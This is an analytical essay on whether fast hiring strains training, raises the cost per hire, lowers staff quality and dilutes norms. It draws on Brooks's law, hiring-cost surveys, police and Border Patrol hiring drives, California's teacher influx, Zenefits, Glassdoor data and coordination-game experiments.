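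Suppose a firm has ten experienced managers, each of whom has time to mentor one new manager a year. It has 20 after one year, 40 after two and 1,280 after seven. The total has no limit, but it can't more than double in a year. If the firm hires 30 new managers in the first year instead of ten, the ten veterans must run a much larger expansion and also mentor three people each. They will probably skimp on the mentoring, so the firm starts its second year with fewer capable managers than its headcount suggests. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. They usually test for it by checking whether firms that grow fast in one period grow more slowly in the next.

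More mentors can't always solve the problem. In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost or worse result of doing something faster. One of their examples was a business degree, where students may learn less in one year than in two even if the school doubles everything except the time. Likewise, an accountant who joins a company in February won't see anyone close the year-end accounts until the year ends, even if she has five mentors.

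### Brooks's law

The best-known version of the argument comes from software engineering. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted this was a gross oversimplification.

In his example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two programmers. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves seven person-months for five people to do in the last month, so they miss the deadline.

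Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if the manager had added nobody, but training alone doesn't account for that delay. Allowing only for training, five people would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have taken five. The rest of the delay has to come from the two other causes Brooks names, dividing the work again among five people and testing it for longer, which together would have to take up three person-months.

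He also counted the links between people. If everyone on a team of n has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three programmers have three links and five have ten. A team of five has to maintain ten links however slowly it grew, but if it grew from three to five in a month, its members also had to form all seven new working relationships in that month.

Brooks's law fails when the work divides into separate pieces, as cotton picking does, when the recruits already know the system, or when enough time remains. If the three programmers had 30 person-months of work left, they would need ten months on their own. With two recruits and a month of training, they would need 6.6 months, and the reorganisation would have to waste a further 17 person-months to cancel that gain. The law applies best to a company that hires in a panic before a launch. It is a poor guide to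 headcount growth in general, because companies mostly hire for work that will last years.

### A worked example of training load

The imaginary engineering team that Will Larson describes in *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth* is detailed enough for a rough estimate of when extra hires stop adding output. The assumptions are:

- The company has 100 trained engineers who work 40 hours a week, five of them on call. Nobody leaves, and the total amount of on-call work stays the same.
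- Recruits arrive together at the start of a six-month period and need all six months to train.
- A recruit does a third of a trained engineer's work, or 13.3 hours' worth a week, and takes up ten hours of a trained engineer's week.
- Each hire requires ten interviews, and each interview takes two hours including preparation and discussion. Spread over six months, that is 0.77 hours a week.
- The company keeps growing at the same rate, so while it trains one intake it interviews for the next, larger one.
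- Only the original engineers teach and interview, without help from AI systems.

Let h be the growth over six months, so that h = 1 means doubling. The company's weekly output, in hours of work per trained engineer, is:

35 + 13.3h − 10h − 0.77h(1 + h)

The last term, for interviewing, grows faster than h because the next group of hires is a fraction h of a workforce that has already grown.

With no hiring, output is 35 hours. If the company doubles in six months, as Uber was doing, output is 36.8 hours, so twice as many people produce about 5% more. Output peaks at 37.1 hours when h is 1.67, or growth from 100 engineers to 267 in six months, about 610% a year. Beyond that rate, every extra recruit reduces output. At the peak, recruits do 60% of the work, and trained engineers have only 15 hours a week left for their own.

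The answer depends heavily on the training time.

| Teaching each recruit needs | Change in output if the company doubles in six months | Six-month growth beyond which hiring adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours a week for six months | −0.6% | 37% |
| 10 hours a week for six months | +5% | 167% |
| 5 hours a week for six months | +19% | about 400% |
| 10 hours a week for three months | +58% | about 270% |

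In the last two rows, the limit is where trained engineers have no hours left to give. Both rows halve the total teaching, from 260 hours per recruit to 130, but shortening the training helps a doubling company far more, because its recruits then spend three months doing a full job. Raising the teaching from ten hours to 12 cuts the limit from 167% to 37%. Larson's ten hours is an illustration, so no real company can use these figures to decide how fast to hire.

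Output mostly recovers once hiring stops, so a small gain in the first six months is a poor reason not to hire. But while the company keeps doubling, it pays two salaries for little more than one engineer's work.

The example favors fast growth by assuming that every recruit needs the same ten hours of teaching, however many others arrive. It also assumes that the veterans' knowledge stays current. Larson points out that a company whose traffic doubles every six months may have to replace each of its systems twice in three years, and even trained engineers then have to learn the new ones.

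### What Swiss and German firms report

Employer surveys allow a more direct test of whether the cost per hire rises with the number of hires. In *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2013) studied 1,001 German firms that had hired skilled workers in the previous three years. The average hire cost about €4,700, or two months' pay. About a third of that was for recruitment (advertisements, interviews and agencies), and the rest was the cost of adaptation (the recruit's lower initial output and any formal training).

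Among firms with similar headcounts and wages, 10% more hires went with a cost per hire about 3.3% higher. If that relationship holds over a larger range, a firm that doubles its hiring pays about 26% more per hire, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 44%. Firms that hired more people relative to their size also had higher costs per hire, which suggests that speed matters and not just size.

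*The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found the same pattern in Switzerland. The average hire cost between 10 and 17 weeks' wages, depending on firm size, while the last person hired could cost up to 24 weeks' wages. A shortage of candidates probably explains part of the cost. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment cut average hiring costs by more than 5%. In Germany, vacancies also took longer to fill at firms that were hiring more people.

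Muehlemann and Pfeifer cite two French studies that don't fit this pattern. One found that the cost per hire falls as firms hire more, and the other found that it stays constant. The cost can fall when much of the expense is fixed, since a recruitment department costs about the same whether it fills five posts or 15.

The German result is also strongest for recruitment costs, which matter less to Penrose's argument than adaptation costs do. Recruitment costs per hire clearly rose with the number of hires. The estimated effect on adaptation costs was just as large, but so imprecise that doubling the number of hires could have done anything from cutting them by a fifth to more than doubling them. The survey included the recruit's lost output and time in training but not the hours that colleagues spent helping her, so it left out most of the load in Larson's example.

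These firms were mostly small, with 24 skilled workers on average, and few can have been tripling their headcount in a year. Hiring took up only 1.9% of the German firms' wage bill, so a company with plenty of capital could afford even twice the cost per hire. If fast hiring does serious damage, it is probably by taking up veterans' time or lowering the quality of the work, and these surveys hardly measured either.

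### Do fast growers slow down?

Tests of the Penrose effect measure growth rather than costs. Tan and Mahoney reviewed the earlier tests in 2007 and called the evidence "supportive, but not robust". Their own findings on Japanese firms in the United States are similarly mixed.

*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005) found that rapid expansion led to slower growth afterwards in industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. That fits Penrose well, since such knowledge takes the most time to pass on. The slowdown also appeared in highly globalised or unionised industries. The working paper behind that article, Tan and Mahoney (2003), also found that Japanese firms in general didn't sustain high employment growth over two successive periods.

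The 2007 study shows why that last finding is weak evidence. It followed 118 Japanese manufacturing investments, whose staff grew by 186% on average between their first and fourth years and by 47% over the next three. But new operations start small, so their percentage growth would normally fall anyway. A better test is whether the ones that grew fastest at first later grew more slowly than the others. On average, later growth was about seven percentage points higher for every extra 100 points of early growth.

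Tan and Mahoney did find that the link between early and later growth varied with how many experienced people the parent company sent from Japan. Expatriates made up 10% of the staff at the average investment's first American operation. Where they made up less than about 4%, the estimates imply that fast early growth led to slower growth later, as Penrose would predict. But the implied slowdown is tiny. Even with no expatriates, 100 points of extra early growth reduced later growth by only about three points. Fast growers also slowed down in industries with unpredictable sales, where managers presumably had more to work out and less time to teach.

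*The Penrose Effect in a Global Semiconductor Industry* (Lai, 2025), a study of 163 firms, reports that rapid expansion in one period may lead to stagnation in the next.

Larger samples seem to give a clearer answer. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) studied 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. It separated organic growth, which comes from hiring, from growth by buying other companies. When a firm's organic growth was ten percentage points higher in one year, it was about one point lower in the next. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and found that organic growth was more than four points lower in the next year.

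Part of this slowdown may come from the method. The Dutch study compares each firm's growth with that firm's own average over the few years observed. One exceptionally good year raises the average, which makes the years around it look poor even if growth is random. With about four observations per firm, as in the Dutch data, random growth alone would produce an apparent fall of about 2.4 points. The Dutch study follows the Swedish study's model, so the same problem probably affects both. With nine observations per firm, as in the Swedish data, the apparent fall would be about 1.1 points, as large as the effect Lockett and colleagues found. These figures are rough because both models also adjust for size, age and other differences, but they make the Swedish result much less convincing.

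The Dutch slowdown is larger than chance would produce on this estimate, but overstretched managers may not be the cause. A firm that takes on 20 people for a one-year contract and then lets them go grows fast and then shrinks. Another firm may have filled all its jobs. Managers may also pause hiring on purpose to let recruits settle in, and the slowdown would then be a sign that they avoided the damage. None of these tests measures what firms paid for each hire.

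### Ways round the limit

If experienced managers are the bottleneck, a firm can try to add them by acquiring another company. That company's managers already know its staff and work, although they don't know the buyer. Lockett and colleagues found that Swedish firms grew faster organically after making acquisitions.

In the Netherlands, the benefit took longer to appear. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slightly reduced organic growth in the following year, especially among small firms, but raised it two to four years later. The later gains were largest at firms that had already grown by at least 20% a year for three years, perhaps because such firms are better at absorbing other companies or are better run in general. Either way, buying a company seems to postpone the work of absorbing people more than it removes it.

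Hiring people who have worked together before should help for a similar reason. If five strangers join a team of five, they have to form 35 new working relationships, 25 with the existing members and ten with one another. Five former colleagues already have those ten, but that is less than a third of the total, and they still have to learn the company's systems and the reasons behind its past decisions. They may also bring habits that the company doesn't want. The acquisition studies are only indirect evidence here, because a hired team doesn't bring a whole business.

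Some firms expand through people they don't employ. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s, by Thompson and by Shane, in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets. Franchisees hire and supervise their own staff, so each new outlet takes less of the parent firm's management time. This works for a restaurant chain with a standard menu, but would be hard to do with a research team.

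A firm can also train the people it already has. Blatter, Muehlemann and colleagues (2016), in *Hiring costs for skilled workers and the supply of firm-provided training*, found that Swiss firms can avoid the rising cost of outside recruitment by training unskilled workers themselves. But somebody has to teach those workers too, so this may not save veterans any time.

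## Do organisations that hire in a rush choose, train and manage people less well?

Hiring drives with a known start date and a record of what happened next are better evidence of how good recruits are than surveys of what firms spend on hiring, which show little about it. Most of these drives took place in the public sector, where auditors, journalists and economists can get the results. Several ended badly, but the employers had usually lowered their standards as well as hiring faster, some of them before the rush began.

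### The Washington police intake of 1989 and 1990

In 1988, during the crack epidemic, Washington, D.C. had to expand its police force to nearly 4,000 officers to receive a large federal payment. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Cities Move to Expand Police, Experts Raise Flags* reports 2,125 recruits over the next two years, while Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* and The Chicago Reporter put the number at 1,500. The Chicago Reporter adds that they arrived within 18 months and made up 35% of the force. The department put some of them on the streets before checking their backgrounds properly, or at all, and many turned out to have criminal pasts.

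Over the next few years, about 200 D.C. officers were arrested, half of them from the 1989 and 1990 classes. In one drugs case in December 1993, ten of the 12 officers arrested had joined during the rush. More than two dozen recruits from the 1989 intake went to prison, according to The Washington Times (2005), and officials concluded that the number of recruits had strained the system and led to poor background checks. A Washington Post series in August 1994 found that the two classes also made up more than half of the officers in disciplinary proceedings. Prosecutors kept a list of 185 officers whose own criminal problems made them useless as witnesses, and half were from those classes.

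Half of the arrested officers were recruits. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, mistakenly summarises the Post series as finding that half of the recruits had been arrested. About 100 arrests among 1,500 recruits is roughly 7%, against roughly 4% for the rest of the force, so the recruits were about twice as likely to be arrested as their colleagues. This difference would disappear if there were really 2,125 recruits and most had stayed, because they would then have made up about half of the force as well as half of the arrests. That is unlikely, because the Post reports that they made up a third of the force. But new officers are also younger than their colleagues, and a fairer comparison would be with earlier recruits at the same stage of their careers.

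The Post also compared Washington with other cities. In 1993, Washington had 79 arrests in a force of 4,220, or about 19 per 1,000 officers, while New York had three per 1,000. The rushed classes were involved in half of Washington's arrests over the period as a whole. If the same was true in 1993, the city would still have had about 14 arrests per 1,000 officers had those recruits behaved no worse than their colleagues. On that estimate, their higher arrest rate explains only about 30% of the gap with New York. Detroit and St. Louis, at roughly 17 and 13 per 1,000, were also closer to Washington than to New York, though Detroit's count included some people who weren't police officers.

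Standards at the D.C. police academy were slipping years before the 1989 hiring rush. GAO's *Information on the Police Recruit Training Program* (1990), a fact sheet from Congress's audit agency, shows that the city cut the pass mark for its entrance test from 60 to 50 out of 100 in 1983. Between July 1987 and March 1988, the academy shortened its course from 817 hours to 593. The chief of police wanted officers on the street as quickly as possible, and the director of training looked for material to remove. In 1988, 39% of recruits failed the final examination at their first attempt, far more than in earlier years, and that October the director abolished it.

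The shorter course may have done less harm than it seems. Of the 224 hours removed, 138 were for remedial lessons and field trips that recruits had said weren't useful. Some classes in the early 1980s had received only about 300 hours of training. In September 1989, 78% of the academy's instructors had more than ten years' experience. But GAO couldn't establish whether the quality of the content had declined, because the academy had kept only seven syllabuses and four handbooks for 46 classes.

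Supervision was also weak, and remained weak. Human Rights Watch reports that the department had stopped reviewing officers' performance in 1985, and that many people blamed the force's problems on cronyism and later budget cuts. The Washington Post (1998) found that the board responsible for reviewing police shootings didn't know about seven fatal ones between 1994 and 1997. A recruit with a bad record is more dangerous in a department that supervises its officers poorly.

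The department had to investigate each applicant and could hire people faster than it could investigate them, so its pace was too fast, even though it wasn't especially fast by the standards of a start-up. Depending on whose count is right, the department took on between 750 and 1,060 people a year, or about 18% to 25% of a force of 4,220. At the average American employer, newcomers make up about 21% of the workforce.

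Jerry Wilson, who ran the same department from 1969 to 1974, told The Christian Science Monitor that it hired 2,000 officers in his first year and a half without serious problems. He was judging his own record, and he conceded that the drug trade had since made the city harder to police. Still, a similar or faster intake in the same city apparently went much better. Human Rights Watch also cites reports that background checks on new recruits were again incomplete in late 1996 and early 1997, when the department was in less of a hurry.

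Spreading the same 1,500 hires over five years would have given the investigators time to do their work and would probably have kept out some of the people who went to prison. But a department that had lowered its pass mark in 1983 and stopped its performance reviews in 1985 might not have used the extra time well.

### Missed warnings and stretched supervisors

In Los Angeles, too, when a corruption scandal broke, police officials said that every officer implicated so far had joined in the late 1980s or early 1990s, when the force was under great pressure to expand. Media Awareness Project's *Los Angeles Police Officials Admit Widespread Lapses* reports that four of them had problems that a standard background check should have uncovered. In the same period, the department hired recruits despite arrests, debts, alcoholism or domestic violence. One official said that people had often missed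 or ignored clear warnings.

An investigator with too many files is likely to miss warnings, but a department under pressure to fill places also has a reason to ignore them deliberately. Hiring more investigators would fix the problem of missed warnings, but the department could still choose to ignore the ones they found.

In New York, an inquiry into police corruption found that 88% of the officers it studied had entered the academy before their background checks were finished, according to a later review by New York City. Without a comparable figure for honest officers, this doesn't show whether early entry is linked to corruption. It does show that a large department had come to treat the check as something it could finish later. Rejecting a recruit is harder once he has a uniform and several weeks of training.

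In 2006, US Border Patrol officials were asked how long it would take to hire 6,000 agents, an increase of about half. They concluded that they needed five years but were given two and a half, a former deputy chief in San Diego told Milwaukee Independent. The agency changed its hiring and training standards, and arrests of employees for misconduct rose. By 2009 it had more than 20,000 agents, about twice as many as in 2001.

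For an agency with 12,000 agents, adding 6,000 in two and a half years means growing by about 18% a year, while adding them over five years means about 8%. At 10% attrition, the newcomer share would have been only slightly higher on the fast schedule, at about 23% compared with 17%. The difference in recruiters' workload was bigger. The agency would have had to hire about 3,300 people in the first year instead of 2,200, which would have required about 50% more background checks, and more instructors and classrooms to match.

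Misconduct is harder to attribute to the rush. In 2012, federal auditors reported that 144 current or former employees of Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had been arrested or indicted for corruption since 2005. They also counted 2,170 arrests for other misconduct, such as drunk driving. But those totals include customs officers and people hired long before the expansion, and a larger workforce would have more arrests even if the rate of misconduct stayed the same.

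Nowrasteh (2017) found that between 2006 and 2016 the Border Patrol dismissed agents for discipline or performance at a much higher rate than other federal law enforcement agencies. He counts people who resigned after being told they faced such action as dismissed. A high dismissal rate may mean that the agency chose recruits badly, but it may also mean that it caught its mistakes, which is the purpose of a trial period. Washington's police might have been better off with more dismissals.

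An earlier expansion offers more direct evidence about supervision. GAO's *Fiscal Year 1999 Hiring Goal Not Met* reports that the number of agents per supervisor rose in seven of the nine sectors on the Mexican border between 1994 and 1998. It rose most around Tucson, from eight to about 11. If a supervisor there divided a 40-hour week equally among the agents, each agent's share would have fallen from five hours to about 3.6.

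This looks like a drawback of growing quickly. Agents need experience before they can supervise others, so the number of supervisors lags behind the number of recruits. Had the agency grown to the same size more slowly, more agents would have had time to qualify for promotion. It could have kept the ratio at eight by promoting people sooner, but its supervisors would then have been less experienced. Neither ratio measures how the agents behaved, though, and eight wasn't necessarily the right number.

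### California's new teachers

In the summer of 1996, California offered schools extra money to cut classes in the first years of primary school from about 30 pupils to 20. Many schools began within weeks. They needed 50% more teachers for those classes, and there weren't enough qualified ones looking for work, so schools hired many people who had never taught and didn't yet hold a full teaching certificate.

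The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin studied the effect on pupils' test scores. They used year-to-year changes in class size, some caused by the new programme and some by ordinary changes in enrolment, and separated the effect of smaller classes from that of less experienced teachers. Smaller classes raised scores in mathematics and reading, but the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers cancelled part of the gain.

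The losses were largest in schools with many poor and minority pupils. Jepsen and Rivkin found in an early version of the study that in some schools where most pupils were Black, worse teaching cancelled the whole benefit of smaller classes. One likely reason is that every school in the state was hiring at once. Experienced teachers could choose among many vacancies, and the schools they left had to replace them with whoever remained. Even a school that decided to expand slowly could have lost its best teachers to one that expanded quickly.

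This is better evidence than the police cases because Jepsen and Rivkin measured results for the people the organisation serves, and could estimate both the benefit of the extra staff and the harm from their inexperience. Fast hiring lowered the average quality of the staff, but it still left pupils in most schools better off than before.

With a slower programme, fewer children would have had a new teacher, and schools could have waited for more people to finish their training. If a school adds 50% more teachers in one year and 10% of the old ones leave, 40% of its staff are new at the end of the year. If it spreads the same growth over five years and 10% still leave each year, about 17% are new at the end of each year. But a child who was seven in 1996 would have spent that year in a class of 30, and would have been 12 when the programme was complete.

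The harm from hiring beginners fades after a year or two as they gain experience. But if a school relaxes its requirements and hires someone who will never teach well, the harm lasts as long as that teacher stays. Slower hiring automatically reduces the harm from inexperience, but it reduces the harm from weak hires only if the school uses the extra time to be more selective.

### Zenefits and the licensing course

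Zenefits, a San Francisco start-up, gave small companies free personnel software and earned commissions by selling them health insurance. It grew from about 15 employees in 2013 to about 1,600 in 2015, roughly tenfold a year. At 10% attrition, about nine in ten employees at the end of each year would have joined during that year, a far larger share than in Washington's police force.

Anyone who sells insurance in the United States needs a state licence. California made applicants spend 52 hours on a preparatory course, which they could take online. Parker Conrad, the founder and chief executive of Zenefits, wrote a small program that kept the course's clock running when nobody was studying. Zenefits employees also sold insurance in states where they weren't licensed.

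Conrad resigned in February 2016. That November, California's insurance department fined Zenefits up to $7 million, with half suspended on condition that the company complied with the law. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered Zenefits to pay $450,000 and Conrad to pay about $534,000 for misleading investors about the company's compliance.

David Sacks, who replaced Conrad as chief executive, told employees that Zenefits had grown too fast and that this had strained its culture and controls. Chief executives rarely admit this so directly, but the explanation also suited Sacks. He had been chief operating officer for over a year, and blaming fast growth reflected better on him than blaming bad management.

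The diagnosis fits the unlicensed sales better than it fits the software. Tracking which of the 50 states each of several hundred salespeople is licensed to sell in is clerical work that a growing company can easily neglect. If the company had hired more slowly, it might have built a proper system in time.

The course is different, because it takes 52 hours, about six and a half working days, whether a company hires ten people a year or a thousand. It would have been just as tedious at a company that hired slowly, and cheating would have saved just as much time per recruit. Speed did make that time more valuable, since every week a salesperson spent studying was a week of lost sales in a race for customers. But Conrad wrote the program himself, and more onboarding can't protect a company from a chief executive who gives new recruits a tool for evading the law. A recruit in her second week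 is also poorly placed to object, because she doesn't know what is normal there.

### Growth and employee satisfaction

All these cases became public because something had gone wrong or because a government wanted to know whether its money had worked, so a sample of ordinary fast-growing companies is a useful check on them. *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) analysed 7,962 reviews of 263 American start-ups, all less than ten years old, from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. Reviewers rate pay and benefits, career opportunities, management, culture and values, and work-life balance out of five, and the study averaged the five ratings.

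It then compared reviews of the same company in different years, according to how fast its headcount had grown in the year before. Satisfaction rose with growth up to a point and then fell. If g is the headcount growth rate, with g = 1 meaning 100%, the estimated change in the score compared with no growth is:

0.401g − 0.146g²

This peaks at about 138%. The table applies the formula to several growth rates.

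| Headcount growth in the previous year | Score compared with no growth |
|---|---|
| 65% (the sample's average) | +0.20 |
| 138% | +0.28 |
| 200% | +0.22 |
| 275% | 0.00 |
| 300% | −0.11 |

On these estimates, people at a company that has just tripled in size are slightly happier than people at one that grew by 65%. Satisfaction doesn't fall back to its level at a company with no growth until growth reaches about 275%. *The Hidden Cost of Startup Growth* (2025), Syracuse University's public summary of the study, quotes Johan Wiklund as saying that moderate growth "can be a strategic choice". That is true, but the study gives employers little reason to think that doubling their staff in a year will make those staff unhappy.

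The turning point is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 175%, and the formula assumes a smooth, symmetrical hump, which real companies may not follow. The effect is also small. Scores averaged 3.59 with a standard deviation of 1.28, and the gap in scores between growth of 138% and growth of 275% is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding the curve to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 41.3% to 41.4%. Bort and colleagues call the support for the curve modest and say that it is strongest among the fastest growers.

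They also searched the written comments for complaints. Faster hiring went with slightly more complaints about office politics, micromanagement, lack of support and a workforce dominated by one sex or race, though the link was close to what chance could produce. It didn't go with more complaints about incompetent or inexperienced managers, which are the complaints one would most expect if hiring quickly overloads managers, as the Penrose effect implies. Rapid sales growth did go with more complaints of this kind. Perhaps too many customers expose weak managers more than too many recruits do.

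Part of the hump may reflect who writes the reviews. A company that grows by 138% with 10% attrition ends the year with about 62% newcomers, and people often like a job best when it is new. The study adjusted for whether reviewers still worked at the company, but not for how long they had been there. It didn't measure turnover either, so it can't show whether the unhappiest people had already left.

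Even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't measure conduct. None of Glassdoor's five ratings covers whether colleagues follow the rules, check their work or treat customers honestly. Lax standards can make a job more pleasant. A Zenefits salesperson who skipped 52 hours of insurance law training saved a week and started earning commission sooner, and a police officer has an easier job if his sergeant never reads his reports. These lapses mostly harm customers, suspects and pupils, who don't review employers on Glassdoor.

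Satisfaction scores can also fall while a company's conduct improves, because employees who had got used to ignoring its rules may be irritated when it starts enforcing them. Satisfaction still matters, because unhappy people leave and their replacements need training. But a start-up at the 138% peak could have satisfied employees who still work very badly.

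## Do a group's norms survive a rapid inflow of newcomers?

Companies rarely record whether their staff still follow unwritten rules, so most of the evidence on how norms survive growth comes from laboratory games, computer models and online communities, where researchers can count the newcomers and see what everybody does. Norms have survived very large inflows when newcomers could see how the group behaved and somebody corrected their mistakes. There is less evidence on the effect of speed itself, because hardly any of these studies compare groups that grew at different speeds.

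### A game that large groups lose

Suppose that 12 people each write one section of a report, and the report is only as good as its worst section. Anyone who works hard while a colleague does the minimum has wasted her effort. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, turned this situation into an experiment, using what economists call the minimum-effort coordination game. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for the time she puts into her section. If she picks c, and the lowest number anyone in the group picks is m, she earns, in dollars:

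0.20 + 0.20m − 0.10c

The table shows the payoffs for three of the seven choices.

| Player's choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | – | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.30 |

Everyone earns most if they all choose 7, and nobody gains by slacking while the others work, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do. Choosing 1 guarantees a player 30 cents, while choosing 7 earns 90 cents if everyone else does the same but loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1. If 1 and 7 were the only options, 7 would earn more on average only if the chance that all the others chose it were above 50%. Each player in a pair would therefore need to be just over 50% confident that the other will choose 7. In a group of 12, each player would need to be about 94% confident in each of the other 11.

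Earlier experiments had found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. By the fifth round, the lowest choice was 7 in 86% of 37 pairs and 1 in all 14 groups of eight or more.

### Growing a group from two people

Weber wanted to know how large organisations coordinate when large groups in the laboratory can't. Most organisations start small, so he started his laboratory groups small too.

Five control groups of 12 students played together from the first round. In another 12 sessions, only two students played for the first several rounds, and the others joined on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. They joined one at a time, except that the last two joined together in one of the three schedules. Players couldn't talk to one another about their choices.

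In nine of these sessions, the students waiting to join sat in the same room and saw the lowest choice on the board after every round. In the other three, they waited in a separate room and joined without knowing how the group had played. The next table gives each group's lowest choice in its fourth round with 12 players.

| | Groups | Lowest choice in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 players | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
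| Grew from 2, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew from 2, newcomers saw nothing | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The control group with a 4 also fell to 1 later. Three of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the history kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew from two players to 12, which no large group had managed in earlier experiments. But growing slowly did not always prevent a decline, since four of the nine had dropped to 1 by the fourth round at full size.

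All three groups whose newcomers weren't shown the history had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members, even though they had also started with pairs that coordinated on 7. In every session, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 the first time they played, so one careless person wasn't to blame. An uninformed newcomer can also weaken a norm before doing anything wrong, because the existing players knew that each newcomer had seen nothing, which gave them a reason to play safe themselves.

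The samples are small. When Weber counted each group as one observation, the differences between the groups that saw the history and the others were not significant at the usual 5% level. The contrast with earlier experiments makes the result more convincing than that test alone would.

The experiment is weaker evidence about speed than its title suggests, because all the growing groups grew slowly. A group that starts with 12 strangers is an extreme case of fast growth, with a newcomer share of 100%, but it also has no norm to pass on. The growing groups' percentage growth rate fell over time, from 50% when the third player joined to 9% when a twelfth joined alone. If the growth rate were the main danger, these groups should have been most likely to collapse at the start. But in all the groups that saw the history and later collapsed, the lowest choice was still above 1 when they had nine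 members. The collapses look more like an effect of size, although in some groups the lowest choice had been slipping since the early additions.

Weber's mathematical model predicts that slower growth works better. In a follow-up experiment, four students acted as managers and decided when to add players. All four grew their groups too quickly at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again, added people more slowly, and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Two successes can't establish much, especially since those managers had also learned from their first attempt, but none of the four saw beforehand that they needed to grow slowly.

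Some groups also developed a norm about growth itself. In one session, the lowest choice fell by one when the group grew, and several players began to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. In one of the groups run by a manager, the players came to expect a fall whenever somebody joined and a rise of exactly one in every round when nobody did, and in later rounds all 12 followed this rule precisely. Employees who are sure the next hiring round will ruin their workplace may likewise stop making an effort before the recruits arrive.

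Later experiments gave players more freedom. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, groups could merge, members could leave, and larger groups had more to gain. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Small founding groups seemed to establish a norm of full effort and a shared trust that nobody would panic over a brief dip, and people who had doubts at first later dropped them. Members who disliked how a group played could go elsewhere, which gave these groups a protection that Weber's lacked.

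### Why dilution need not destroy a culture

In Weber's game, one low choice lowers everyone's payoff. Under many norms, one person's lapse does less harm. If one cook in ten leaves dirty pans in the sink, the kitchen is slightly messier, but the other nine have no reason to stop washing up.

In a model first published in 1991, Harrison and Carroll gave each member of an organisation a level of enculturation, meaning how far she has adopted its ways. Hiring brings in people at various levels, socialisation changes those levels, and departures remove some people. In the simulations, a culture could remain stable through rapid growth, because the organisation kept selecting and socialising people as it expanded. This differs from the common-sense prediction that newcomers dilute a culture, so that a company which keeps tripling soon has hardly any of its original culture left.

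A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Give everyone a score between 0 and 1 for how closely they follow the norms. Recruits arrive with a score of 0.5. Over each year, leaders and colleagues correct everybody enough to remove a fraction m of the gap between their score and 1. If s is the newcomer share, A is this year's average score and A′ is next year's, then:

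1 − A′ = (1 − m) × [(1 − s)(1 − A) + 0.5s]

The first term in the square brackets is the gap that veterans still have, and the second is the gap that recruits bring. If the company grows at the same rate every year, the average gap settles at a fixed level. The table gives that level for three growth rates, assuming 10% attrition.

| Headcount growth rate | Newcomer share | Firm correction (half the gap each year) | Weak correction (a tenth of the gap each year) |
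|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 200% | 70% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Faster growth lowers the score in both columns, so newcomers do dilute a company's norms. But a company that triples every year and corrects people firmly stays closer to its norms than one that never grows and corrects people weakly. Even if the firm company keeps tripling forever, its culture doesn't fall all the way to the norms recruits bring with them.

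We can use the same formula to compare the two firms that grow from 1,000 people to 3,000, one in a single year and the other at 30% a year. If both correct people firmly and start at 0.95, the fast firm drops to 0.82 in the year it triples, then stops growing and is back to 0.94 three years later. The slow firm drops to 0.88 and stays there for as long as it keeps hiring. The fast firm's drop is deeper but shorter, and both firms average about 0.9 over the four years, so dilution alone lowers the average by about the same amount at either speed.

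Fast growth does worse than that if the correction weakens during rapid hiring, which is likely when each veteran has more than two recruits to watch. If the fast firm removes only a quarter of the gap in its first year, its score drops to 0.73. The score still recovers to 0.93 by the fourth year because the formula doesn't include permanent damage.

A burst of hiring does lasting damage to a norm only if the norm has a point of no return, as in Weber's game, where nearly every group that fell to 1 stayed there. A norm of reporting colleagues' mistakes may work like this. An engineer reports a mistake if she expects others to support her, and if most of the people around her are new and silent, she may stop. The next recruits then never see anyone report a mistake. A norm about washing pans probably has no such threshold, so it can survive a burst of hiring that destroys the reporting norm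 in the same company.

Choosing recruits who already share the norms makes the dip much smaller. If they arrive with a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and correction is firm, the fast-growing firm's score falls only to about 0.92. This is one reason the poor background checks in Washington's police force mattered so much.

Whom newcomers influence also matters. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, ran simulations in which every member influences every other, and people whose cultures are similar come to influence one another more. Influence among people who had joined at the same time helped keep the culture stable as turnover rose, though one might have expected each intake to form a faction. Perhaps recruits who mostly talk to each other do less to change the veterans. But a stable culture isn't necessarily a good one, and a firm may struggle to teach recruits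 who talk mainly among themselves.

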